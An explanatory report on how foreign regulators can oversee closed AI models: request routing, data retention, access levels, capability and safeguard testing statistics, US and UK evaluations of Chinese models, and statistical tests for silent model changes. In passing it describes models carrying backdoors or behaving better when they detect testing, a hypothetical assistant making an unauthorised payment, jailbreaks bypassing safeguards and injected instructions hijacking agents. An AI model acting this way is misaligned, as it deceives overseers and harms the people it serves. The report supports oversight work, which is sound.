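# Monitoring closed foreign AI models and the case for domestic compute control

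## What an overseer abroad can and cannot see

Ministries, hospitals and firms in many countries now do part of their work with AI models that a company in another country built and runs. Most of the strongest models are closed, which means the developer does not publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's own service or a cloud company's. Overseeing such a model from abroad means finding out what it can do, how it behaves and what people use it for, while the machines, the engineers and most of the records are in another country. "Foreign" here means foreign to the overseer, so an American model is foreign in Ottawa or Berlin and a Chinese one is foreign in Washington. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, traces much of the recent government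 spending on domestic AI to a fear of relying on a few suppliers and their home countries.

In February 2026, for example, Rwanda's government signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic is to support the Ministry of Health's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality. It is also to give programmers across the government access to Claude, training, and credits for its API, through which software sends requests to a model and receives replies. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation describes the same plan in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* and stresses country ownership. Neither announcement gives the route that requests take or the servers' location, so the path below is an illustration based on what companies that run such services publish about them.

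### The path of one request

Suppose a clinician asks the ministry's software whether a smear result calls for a second test. The software adds a system prompt (standing instructions, here written by the ministry's programmers), the relevant pages of the patient's file and perhaps a national guideline. It then sends all of this with the question to an endpoint, the address for reaching one particular model. Up to this point, the whole process is visible to the ministry and to no one else.

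Then the service picks a data centre. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells access to Claude and other models through a product called Bedrock, and AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists three options. The customer can keep the request in one region, let it move within a geography (the US, the EU, Asia-Pacific, Japan or Australia), or let it go to any commercial region, which is cheaper for some models. Google Cloud likewise warns that its global endpoint does not guarantee any particular location. Anthropic's own API gives less choice. Its *Data residency* rules let the customer pick "global", the default, or "us", which costs 10% more, and Anthropic stores data at rest only in the United States. A ministry in Kigali that uses this API therefore cannot choose to have its requests answered in Africa.

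Classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect, check the text before the main model answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, plus a general category for everything else. The biological category is the greatest concern for a health ministry, because Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life-science work can trigger it. Anthropic also tells users that in Claude's apps, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A laboratory report could therefore trigger a check even if the clinician typed nothing unusual. OpenAI has similar checks. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes checks that can delay or withhold a reply, including through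 the API, and its *Cyber Safety* page describes rerouting some requests in Codex, its coding tool.

A blocked request may be refused or answered by a different, often weaker model. On Anthropic's API, the customer decides whether to allow this fallback. The reply names the model that answered and usually gives the category of the block. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, and after one fallback it can send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. A ministry that stores only the text of the answers will not know which model wrote them. Professional testers had the same problem in June 2026. The newsletter The Batch reported, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, and that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals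 on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

If the request gets through, inference begins. The trained model runs on the provider's compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It also generates internal activity, a probability for each possible next token and often a long passage of reasoning. The only part of this that the ministry can get from Anthropic is a summary of the reasoning. A prompt that asks for the full reasoning in the answer can trigger a classifier. The filters can also cut a reply off halfway, and Anthropic tells customers to discard such partial replies.

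Who else sees the exchange depends on who runs the servers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customer's prompts and replies. However, under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

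Anthropic holds the text on its own platform. Its *Covered Models* policy sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for models that the company thinks carry elevated risk if misused, with a temporary exemption for some business customers. Anthropic's staff cannot read the text by default, but *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows a small group of reviewers to do so, for example when an automated system has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Text that a customer sends through "Amazon Bedrock" stays with AWS, while Anthropic handles text sent through "Claude Platform on AWS".

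| Point on the path | The ministry | The company that runs the servers | The developer, if AWS runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, patient, purpose | Everything | Only what the prompt contains | Nothing |
| Place of inference | The setting it chose; on Anthropic's API, also a field in the reply | The actual location | Nothing about this request |
| Filters | That a block occurred, usually its category, and which model answered | The classifier's verdict; for some models, up to 30 days or more of text | How the filters work, but not this request |
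| The model at work | At most a summary of its reasoning | The running model | The weights and the training history, but not this request |
| Reply | Everything | For some models, a stored copy | Nothing |

The table has no column for governments because, by default, none of them handles the traffic. Rwanda's health ministry sees its own traffic because it is a customer. A Rwandan regulator would see neither the ministry's traffic nor requests from private clinics unless the customer or the supplier handed them over. The American government is in the same position until it makes a legal demand. Anthropic promises to delete the text, with exceptions for safety investigations and for data the law requires it to keep. A state can gain access through the second exception.

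### Home state, importing state, host state

Up to three countries have a claim on that one request. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer, the importing state is the one whose people and institutions use the model, and the host state is the one where the servers are. If Rwanda's ministry used Claude through Bedrock with routing inside the EU, the home state would be the United States, the importing state would be Rwanda, and the host state would be whichever EU country had capacity at that moment, perhaps Ireland for one request and Germany for the next. AWS keeps any stored copy in the region that processed the request, so the copy's location would change too. Under global routing, the ministry could not name the host state in advance at all.

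The developer's home state can give it orders and restrict its exports, as the United States did in June 2026. The state that hosts the machines can reach them and any text on them. The importing state can reach its own users and any offices or servers the supplier keeps there. It can also set conditions for entry to its market, though such conditions give the EU more leverage than Rwanda. Ownership complicates this, since a data centre in Ireland may belong to an American firm. Stanford HAI points out that "compute sovereignty" can refer to the territory, the nationality of the owner or the nationality of the chip supplier, and a country can have the first without the other two.

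### The access ladder

Auditors usually distinguish three increasing levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the reasoning text or log probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible next token). With white-box access, the tester can examine the weights and internal activity, and can usually retrain the model.

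Authors define the levels of access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to the reasoning text as black-box and retraining on the tester's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" to mean having a deployment's logs, system prompts and tool records, with no view into the model. An overseer who negotiates for "grey-box access" should write down which of these it means.

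Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyse a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant, running on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised payment. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's reference store, hostile instructions hidden in its input, a model update or weak controls on payments. The firm can check its logs and replay the parts of the system it controls. The model's provider can check the training data. The outside regulator can see only the harmful outputs, so it must experiment on a substitute model and report its conclusions with much less confidence. In the Rwandan case, the ministry would be in the firm's position and a Rwandan regulator would be in the outside regulator's.

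Most foreign overseers have less than black-box access, the lowest level that researchers describe. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, black-box access includes being able to test a model before release, switch off its classifiers, and query a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Someone who buys an ordinary account can do none of this, so safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may leave the sample too small for a firm result.

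Still, there is a good argument for black-box testing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car, and compare access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They consider black-box access the minimum any auditor should have, because training data and design documents do not settle how the finished system behaves (the same data can produce many different models), whereas a reply from the system is evidence about that system. That was a safe assumption for most services, but it now needs a qualification. When a service uses filters and fallbacks, a reply is evidence about the service, and the tester has to check which model inside it was responsible.

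Other evidence is not on the ladder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, documentation, logs and the developer's organisational records. Interviews with staff also belong in this category. Cen and Alur explain that such evidence matters because no amount of querying can establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of American law depends on intent. Outsiders currently get this evidence, and access at the higher rungs, largely at the developer's discretion, unless a law or contract gives them a right to it.

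### Five questions

An overseer in an importing state wants answers to five questions, and its view of the evidence differs from one to the next.

1. What can the model do? Anyone with an account can set it tasks, but the filters distort the result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% in Vals AI's test when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither figure is the ability of Fable 5 alone.

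2. Do its safeguards hold? Outsiders can attack them and see what gets through. The developer can retune its classifiers at any time, though, so a good result describes the day of the test.

3. Does it hide behaviour? A model may contain a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only after a particular trigger, or it may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Charnock and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors; white-box access reveals more, because the tester can look inside the model instead of guessing at the trigger.

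4. Has it changed? Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider's silent update can make an earlier finding impossible to reproduce, and they list proof of the model's version as an unsolved problem. The model name in a reply is only the provider's word.

5. What is it doing in the country? The users are within the importing state's reach, which ought to make this the easiest of the five. But the ministry has its own logs, AWS has some weeks of some customers' text, Anthropic has some weeks of others', and nobody has the whole picture.

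### Open-weight models

Many of these limits disappear when a foreign model's weights are published. The overseer can download the file and run it on its own machines, without a company's filters or a foreign host state in between. It can examine the weights and internal activity, the core of white-box access, without asking anyone, though it may still lack the training data and the developer's records. The fourth question becomes almost trivial to answer, because a digital fingerprint of the file shows whether two copies are the same. Stanford HAI sees joint work on open-source software as one way for countries to reduce their dependence without building everything themselves.

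But anyone else can also download an open-weight model and retrain it, so the version that does harm may not be the one the developer released. Charnock and colleagues consider retraining tests especially valuable for such models for this reason. Suppliers may also have no record of how the model is used. Even on Bedrock, AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's closed models, and a copy on a private server can run without leaving a record with any company.

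No one can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working, whatever its home state orders. By contrast, Anthropic was able to pull its latest Claude models from circulation in June 2026 because the weights were on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. An overseer gets the advantages of open weights only for the copy it runs itself. A clinic that uses an open-weight model through a foreign company's app can only send text and read replies, and has no proof that the model on the server matches the published file.

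## Testing capabilities and safeguards through a public interface

An overseer abroad who has no special arrangement with the developer can still buy an account and test the model. Suppose a regulator in Kigali wants to know whether the model behind the health ministry's software could help someone break into a hospital's network, and whether its safeguards would stop that person. The regulator needs a capability test to find the most the model can do, and a safeguard test to find how much of that a malicious customer could get out of the service.

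### How an outside evaluation runs

The regulator first defines the threat, including the attacker's skill, because a model that lets a beginner do an expert's work is a bigger problem than one that saves an expert an afternoon. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its short cyber tasks by the skill they require. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 tasks, which range from 18 suited to someone with a general technical background to 8 that require ten or more years in security. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate flaws. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The regulator would want both kinds of task because a model may complete each step separately but still fail to carry out a long attack.

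The regulator should use the same types of account as the country's users, because filters can differ between an app, a developer's API and a cloud platform. It should then record everything it can hold constant: the model name and version, the date, the region, the system prompt, the reasoning level, the randomness setting, the tools and the token limit. An unannounced change to a closed model partway through would spoil the test.

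The regulator then has to elicit the model's best performance and repeat each task, because answers to the same prompt can vary in quality. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task and ten runs at the range. Whether to report the average or the best attempt depends on the threat. The average is more relevant to a hospital whose staff use the model, and the best attempt to an attacker who can keep trying until one works.

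Capability tests are easy to score when a program can check whether an attack worked. In safeguard tests, the tester has to judge text, and a reply that agrees to help may contain nothing useful. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore scores compliance and relevant detail separately. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) often reduced the detail in this Chinese model's replies.

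A score means little without a comparison, so the regulator gives the same tasks, under the same limits, to models it already knows. CAISI combines such results into one scale by estimating an ability θᵢ for each model i and a difficulty δⱼ for each task j. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI sets the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

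Last, the regulator reports its uncertainty, which is often larger than the headline result suggests. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The best closed models completed it in seven of ten, with an interval of 35% to 93%.

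### Weak model or weak test?

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester failed to bring out its full ability. Testers call the second problem poor elicitation, and small choices can cause it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, CAISI got scores 5–10% lower. CAISI also tends to get lower results than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, and thinks its prompts, tools and token budgets are the likely reason.

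Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once, which shows that it can. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models it tested and expects that it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

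The regulator can check its testing by reproducing a score that the developer has published. CAISI did this for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, before trusting its other results. The regulator can also allow more tokens per task and see whether the result changes. AISI gave its comparison models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, on its full set of 96 tasks, and got the same pairings.

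Developers have an incentive to show their models at their best. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. Some of the difference may come from elicitation, but much of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of its tasks are private, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Even so, a careful regulator would report that its staff could not get the model to do a task, and how much time and money they spent trying, rather than claim that the model cannot do it.

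### How many clean trials are enough

Safeguard tests are also difficult because the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose the service fails on a share p of requests, and the regulator runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the regulator sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this value is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

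To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If it sees one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so it needs about 47,000 trials. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures a day in a country that sends the service a million requests a day.

Sending 30,000 short questions is feasible and takes about three and a half days at one every ten seconds. Long tasks are too expensive to run that many times. AISI puts the cost of one full run on its range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 30,000 runs would cost over $2.5 million. Published safeguard tests are much smaller. CAISI's private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 entries, and a model that refused all 30 could still comply with nearly one in ten requests of that kind.

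This also affects what the regulator should presume before testing. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis, which stands until the evidence overturns it, to a legal presumption. With 30 trials, the presumption almost decides the outcome. A service that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing all 30, so a clean result would leave the presumption in place whether the regulator began by assuming that the service fails that often or that it is safe.

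The 3/n bound also depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. The first is that the trials are independent. A regulator that writes 300 prompts and makes 100 small variations of each has 30,000 trials, but if one variation of a prompt fails, the others probably will too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound becomes roughly 1 in 900. Trials within one conversation are even less independent, because a filter that reacts to one question can change how the service handles the next.

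The other condition is that the test prompts resemble the country's real ones, including in language, because a model's answers can change with the language of the prompt. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on politically sensitive questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If Rwanda tested a model in English, the results would therefore be poor evidence of how it handles requests in Kinyarwanda. The best source of realistic prompts is the ministry's own logs, if it keeps them and is allowed to use them.

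Attackers search for prompts that work, rather than sending representative ones, and try again when they fail. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The regulator should therefore report the failure rate per attempt for ordinary use and, for deliberate misuse, the chance of at least one failure in a stated number of attempts.

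### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The American government has run a series of tests, most of which show what an importing state can do with a foreign model when the weights are public. The series began in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models. That evaluation used 19 benchmarks and four American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The table shows those results alongside the later ones.

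| Chinese models and evaluation | American reference models | Capability | Safeguards or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1; NIST, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking; CAISI, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modest improvement on V3.1; 40% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in other languages tested |
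| DeepSeek V4 Pro; CAISI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | None published |
| GLM-5.2; CAISI, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Overall like GPT-5.2, six months older; in cyber like Opus 4.6, four months older | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3; UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Recent closed models | 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on browser software | Safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work |

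The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the standard error of 2 points. A regulator that tested only science questions like these would have concluded that the two models were equally capable. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, scored 57.2%.

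Safeguard results also vary with the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an obviously criminal purpose, even with a jailbreak, but refused none of the exploit-writing tasks. CAISI interprets this to mean that the model's safeguards depend on an openly malicious framing. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, whereas in 2025 agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions.

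NIST found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the absolute rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one dataset, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English replies and 12% of its Chinese replies, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

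To test GLM-5.2 and compare it with DeepSeek models, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, sending nothing to the developers' APIs. Ticong reports the same for the 2025 tests and infers that the censorship had to be in the models themselves, since no company filter was involved. For Kimi K3, however, UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, before the promised release of the weights, and they could run only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

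If GLM-5.2 had been a closed model, CAISI would have needed Z.ai's help to do most of what it did. CAISI chose the number format, a compressed one that Z.ai itself appears to use, and checked that the compression had not damaged the results. It could keep the model file and repeat the test in a year. Z.ai also never saw the questions, whereas sending a private test through a developer's API reveals it to that developer.

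CAISI tested the models rather than the Chinese companies' services, and it warns that results through those companies' APIs may differ, especially for safeguards and security. A country whose citizens use DeepSeek's own app would have to test the app as well.

The safeguard comparison is also uneven. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI left the American services' external filters on, as ordinary customers use them, but added none to the Chinese models, because someone who hosts those models gets none. This is fair for a company choosing between the two, but it may favor the American side as a comparison of the models themselves. CAISI also works for a government that wants American models to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". Its published methods and independent tests by others are therefore important.

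### The British comparison

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On the short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model in cyber when it came out. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave less weight to the cyber ranges than to the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

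The two institutes sometimes work together, so they are not fully independent. But they used different sets of tasks, and both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. This makes it less likely that poor elicitation by one institute explains the result.

A lag measured in months can mislead when progress comes in jumps. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat it. Kimi K3, released in July, is an example of the problem. It reached step 17 of the range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall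 scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

By November, the direction of the gap was in dispute. In a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity no longer exists. Its main evidence is an American developer's claim in September that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could write complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That would be a large improvement on GLM-5.2, and the claim comes from a competitor, in a report that recommends building an American alternative. The committees also cite NIST's finding that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which could be true even if it were well behind closed models.

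Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also from November, suggests that the general gap may be growing to as much as nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to chips and find it harder to train on American models' outputs. Both could be right, since cyber skill and general ability can improve at different rates. Overseers are therefore better off testing the newest model on the threat they care about than relying on an estimate of the gap.

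### What distorts a test of a closed model

Because of filters and fallbacks, some of the regulator's questions will never reach the model it wants to measure. If the service sends a share f of them to a substitute, the score is

S = (1 − f)·a + f·b,

where a is the main model's success rate on the questions it answers and b is the substitute's success rate on the rest.

Filters can divert a large share of a benchmark's questions, as Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond show. The model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. If the same questions were diverted both times, Fable 5 correctly answered 56% of the full set and Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 37%. The filters must therefore have diverted between 37% and 44% of the questions. Fable 5 got at least 89% of the rest right, but these scores don't show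 how it would have done on the diverted ones.

To limit the errors that fallbacks to another model cause, the regulator should start a new conversation for every trial, so that one fallback does not carry over to the next question, and record which model gave each reply. It should also report the share of questions diverted as a separate result. But the filters stay on in an ordinary account. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the external filters, and only the developer of a closed model can provide such versions.

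A safeguard test should include the provider's filters, because a real attacker would face them too. But the provider can change those filters, so the results go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the American government barred foreigners from using the model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic then added stricter classifiers and admitted that they might flag harmless requests more often. A test from Fable 5's first days and one from July would therefore have measured different services, even though both were called Fable 5.

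The same episode shows how a regional block can end a test. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone for about three weeks. A foreign regulator halfway through its 30,000 trials would have had to stop. If a model is only unavailable in Rwanda, Rwanda's regulator can connect through another country, but then it learns how the service treats customers in that country.

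Rate limits reduce the number of trials or spread them over weeks, during which the service may change. Terms of service can be a more serious obstacle. They often forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or usage limits, which safeguard tests do deliberately. The developer can close the account, and a private research group may fear a lawsuit. A regulator can rely on either a law that protects such testing or the developer's permission, but asking for permission alerts the developer that a test is coming.

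### Announced and unannounced tests

In an announced test, the developer can raise the rate limits, approve attacks on the safeguards, explain strange errors and turn off filters. It also knows which account belongs to the regulator, so it could give that account stricter filters or more computing power than an ordinary customer such as a clinic gets. An engineer could also change the test conditions without meaning to cheat, by clearing an obstacle for an important customer.

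An unannounced test shows what ordinary customers receive, but it is usually smaller than an announced one. It is also hard to keep secret, because thousands of malicious-looking requests from a new account do not look like ordinary use. Spreading the requests over many accounts hides them better but may break more of the developer's terms. Testing downloaded weights avoids these problems. Z.ai, for example, had no opportunity to treat CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2 differently from anyone else's.

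For a closed model, the regulator can combine the two by running its large test from the announced account and sending a random sample of the same prompts from an ordinary account during the same days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 8% and 12% at 95% confidence, it needs about 880 prompts per account. The regulator has better grounds to rely on the large test if the rates match, and a specific question for the developer if they differ. The comparison would not expose a model that recognises the test questions, because both accounts send the same ones.

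## Detecting when the model behind an interface has changed

The regulator in Kigali now has dated test results. They describe the service as it was on those dates, and the developer can change it without telling anyone. Repeating the full evaluation every week would cost too much, so the regulator needs a cheap way to detect a change before paying to find out whether it matters.

### Why a test result expires

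A model's reply depends on its weights, the system prompt, and the software and chips that run it. A change to any of these can make an old test result wrong. The developer may retrain the model to stop a new jailbreak, or quantise it (store the weights with less precision) to make it cheaper to run. Many developers sell "pinned" versions, whose names imply that they will stay the same, but customers have no direct way to check.

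The system prompt is the easiest part to change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A regulator testing Grok through the API with its own system prompt would probably have noticed nothing, because the change was to the version on X.

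Serving software can also fail while the weights and the prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributes traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

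Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault, and finished the repairs on 18 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The developer needed three weeks even with full access to its own machines, so an outsider running a monthly benchmark would have done no better. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, a test of 100 independent questions has a 45% chance of missing those servers entirely.

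The share of misdirected requests also depended on how users reached the model. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a regulator testing through Bedrock would have learned almost nothing about what customers of Anthropic's own API were getting. The routing was also "sticky": a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. A tester could therefore send many questions in one session and get only normal answers or only degraded ones. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had again traced complaints about Claude Code to specific technical causes and published a postmortem.

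### Comparing two sets of replies

Because replies to the same prompt vary, the regulator has to compare distributions of replies. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service gave reply y to prompt x at the time of the evaluation, and Q(y | x) the probability that it does so today. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the prompts in the test. The regulator has only samples from each distribution.

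Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this form and proposed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It measures how alike two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count k. If y and y′ are two earlier replies to a prompt, and z and z′ are two later ones, the distance between the distributions is

E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

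where E denotes an average. If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the expression is zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

Chance alone will make the measured distance differ from zero, so the regulator needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. It can estimate this with a permutation test, pooling the old and new replies, shuffling them into two random groups and recomputing the distance many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the regulator rejects the hypothesis that the service is unchanged.

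In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies to each and 50 tokens per reply, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It also detected retraining more than half the time after just 42 training steps, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This helps an overseer who doesn't know what the developer might change, because retraining a model in one area also affects its replies in others.

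Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, some by more than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The method is much worse at detecting subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that its statistical power to detect 8-bit quantised versions of a smaller model stayed below 20%. It also needs so many tokens that running it continuously on many endpoints is expensive. DailyBench, a project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

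### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" as a prompt and requesting one token in reply. Where the service allows it, they also request the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These provide more information than the sampled token alone because they show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens.

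These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the servers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may send it to different chips. The method therefore collects N responses in each period and averages the log probability of each token. If āᵢ is the earlier average for token i, b̄ᵢ is the later one, and n different tokens appear across both periods, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference

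S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

If a token is missing from one response because it fell below the service's cut-off, the method gives it the lowest value in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. As before, a permutation test on the 2N responses turns S into a p-value.

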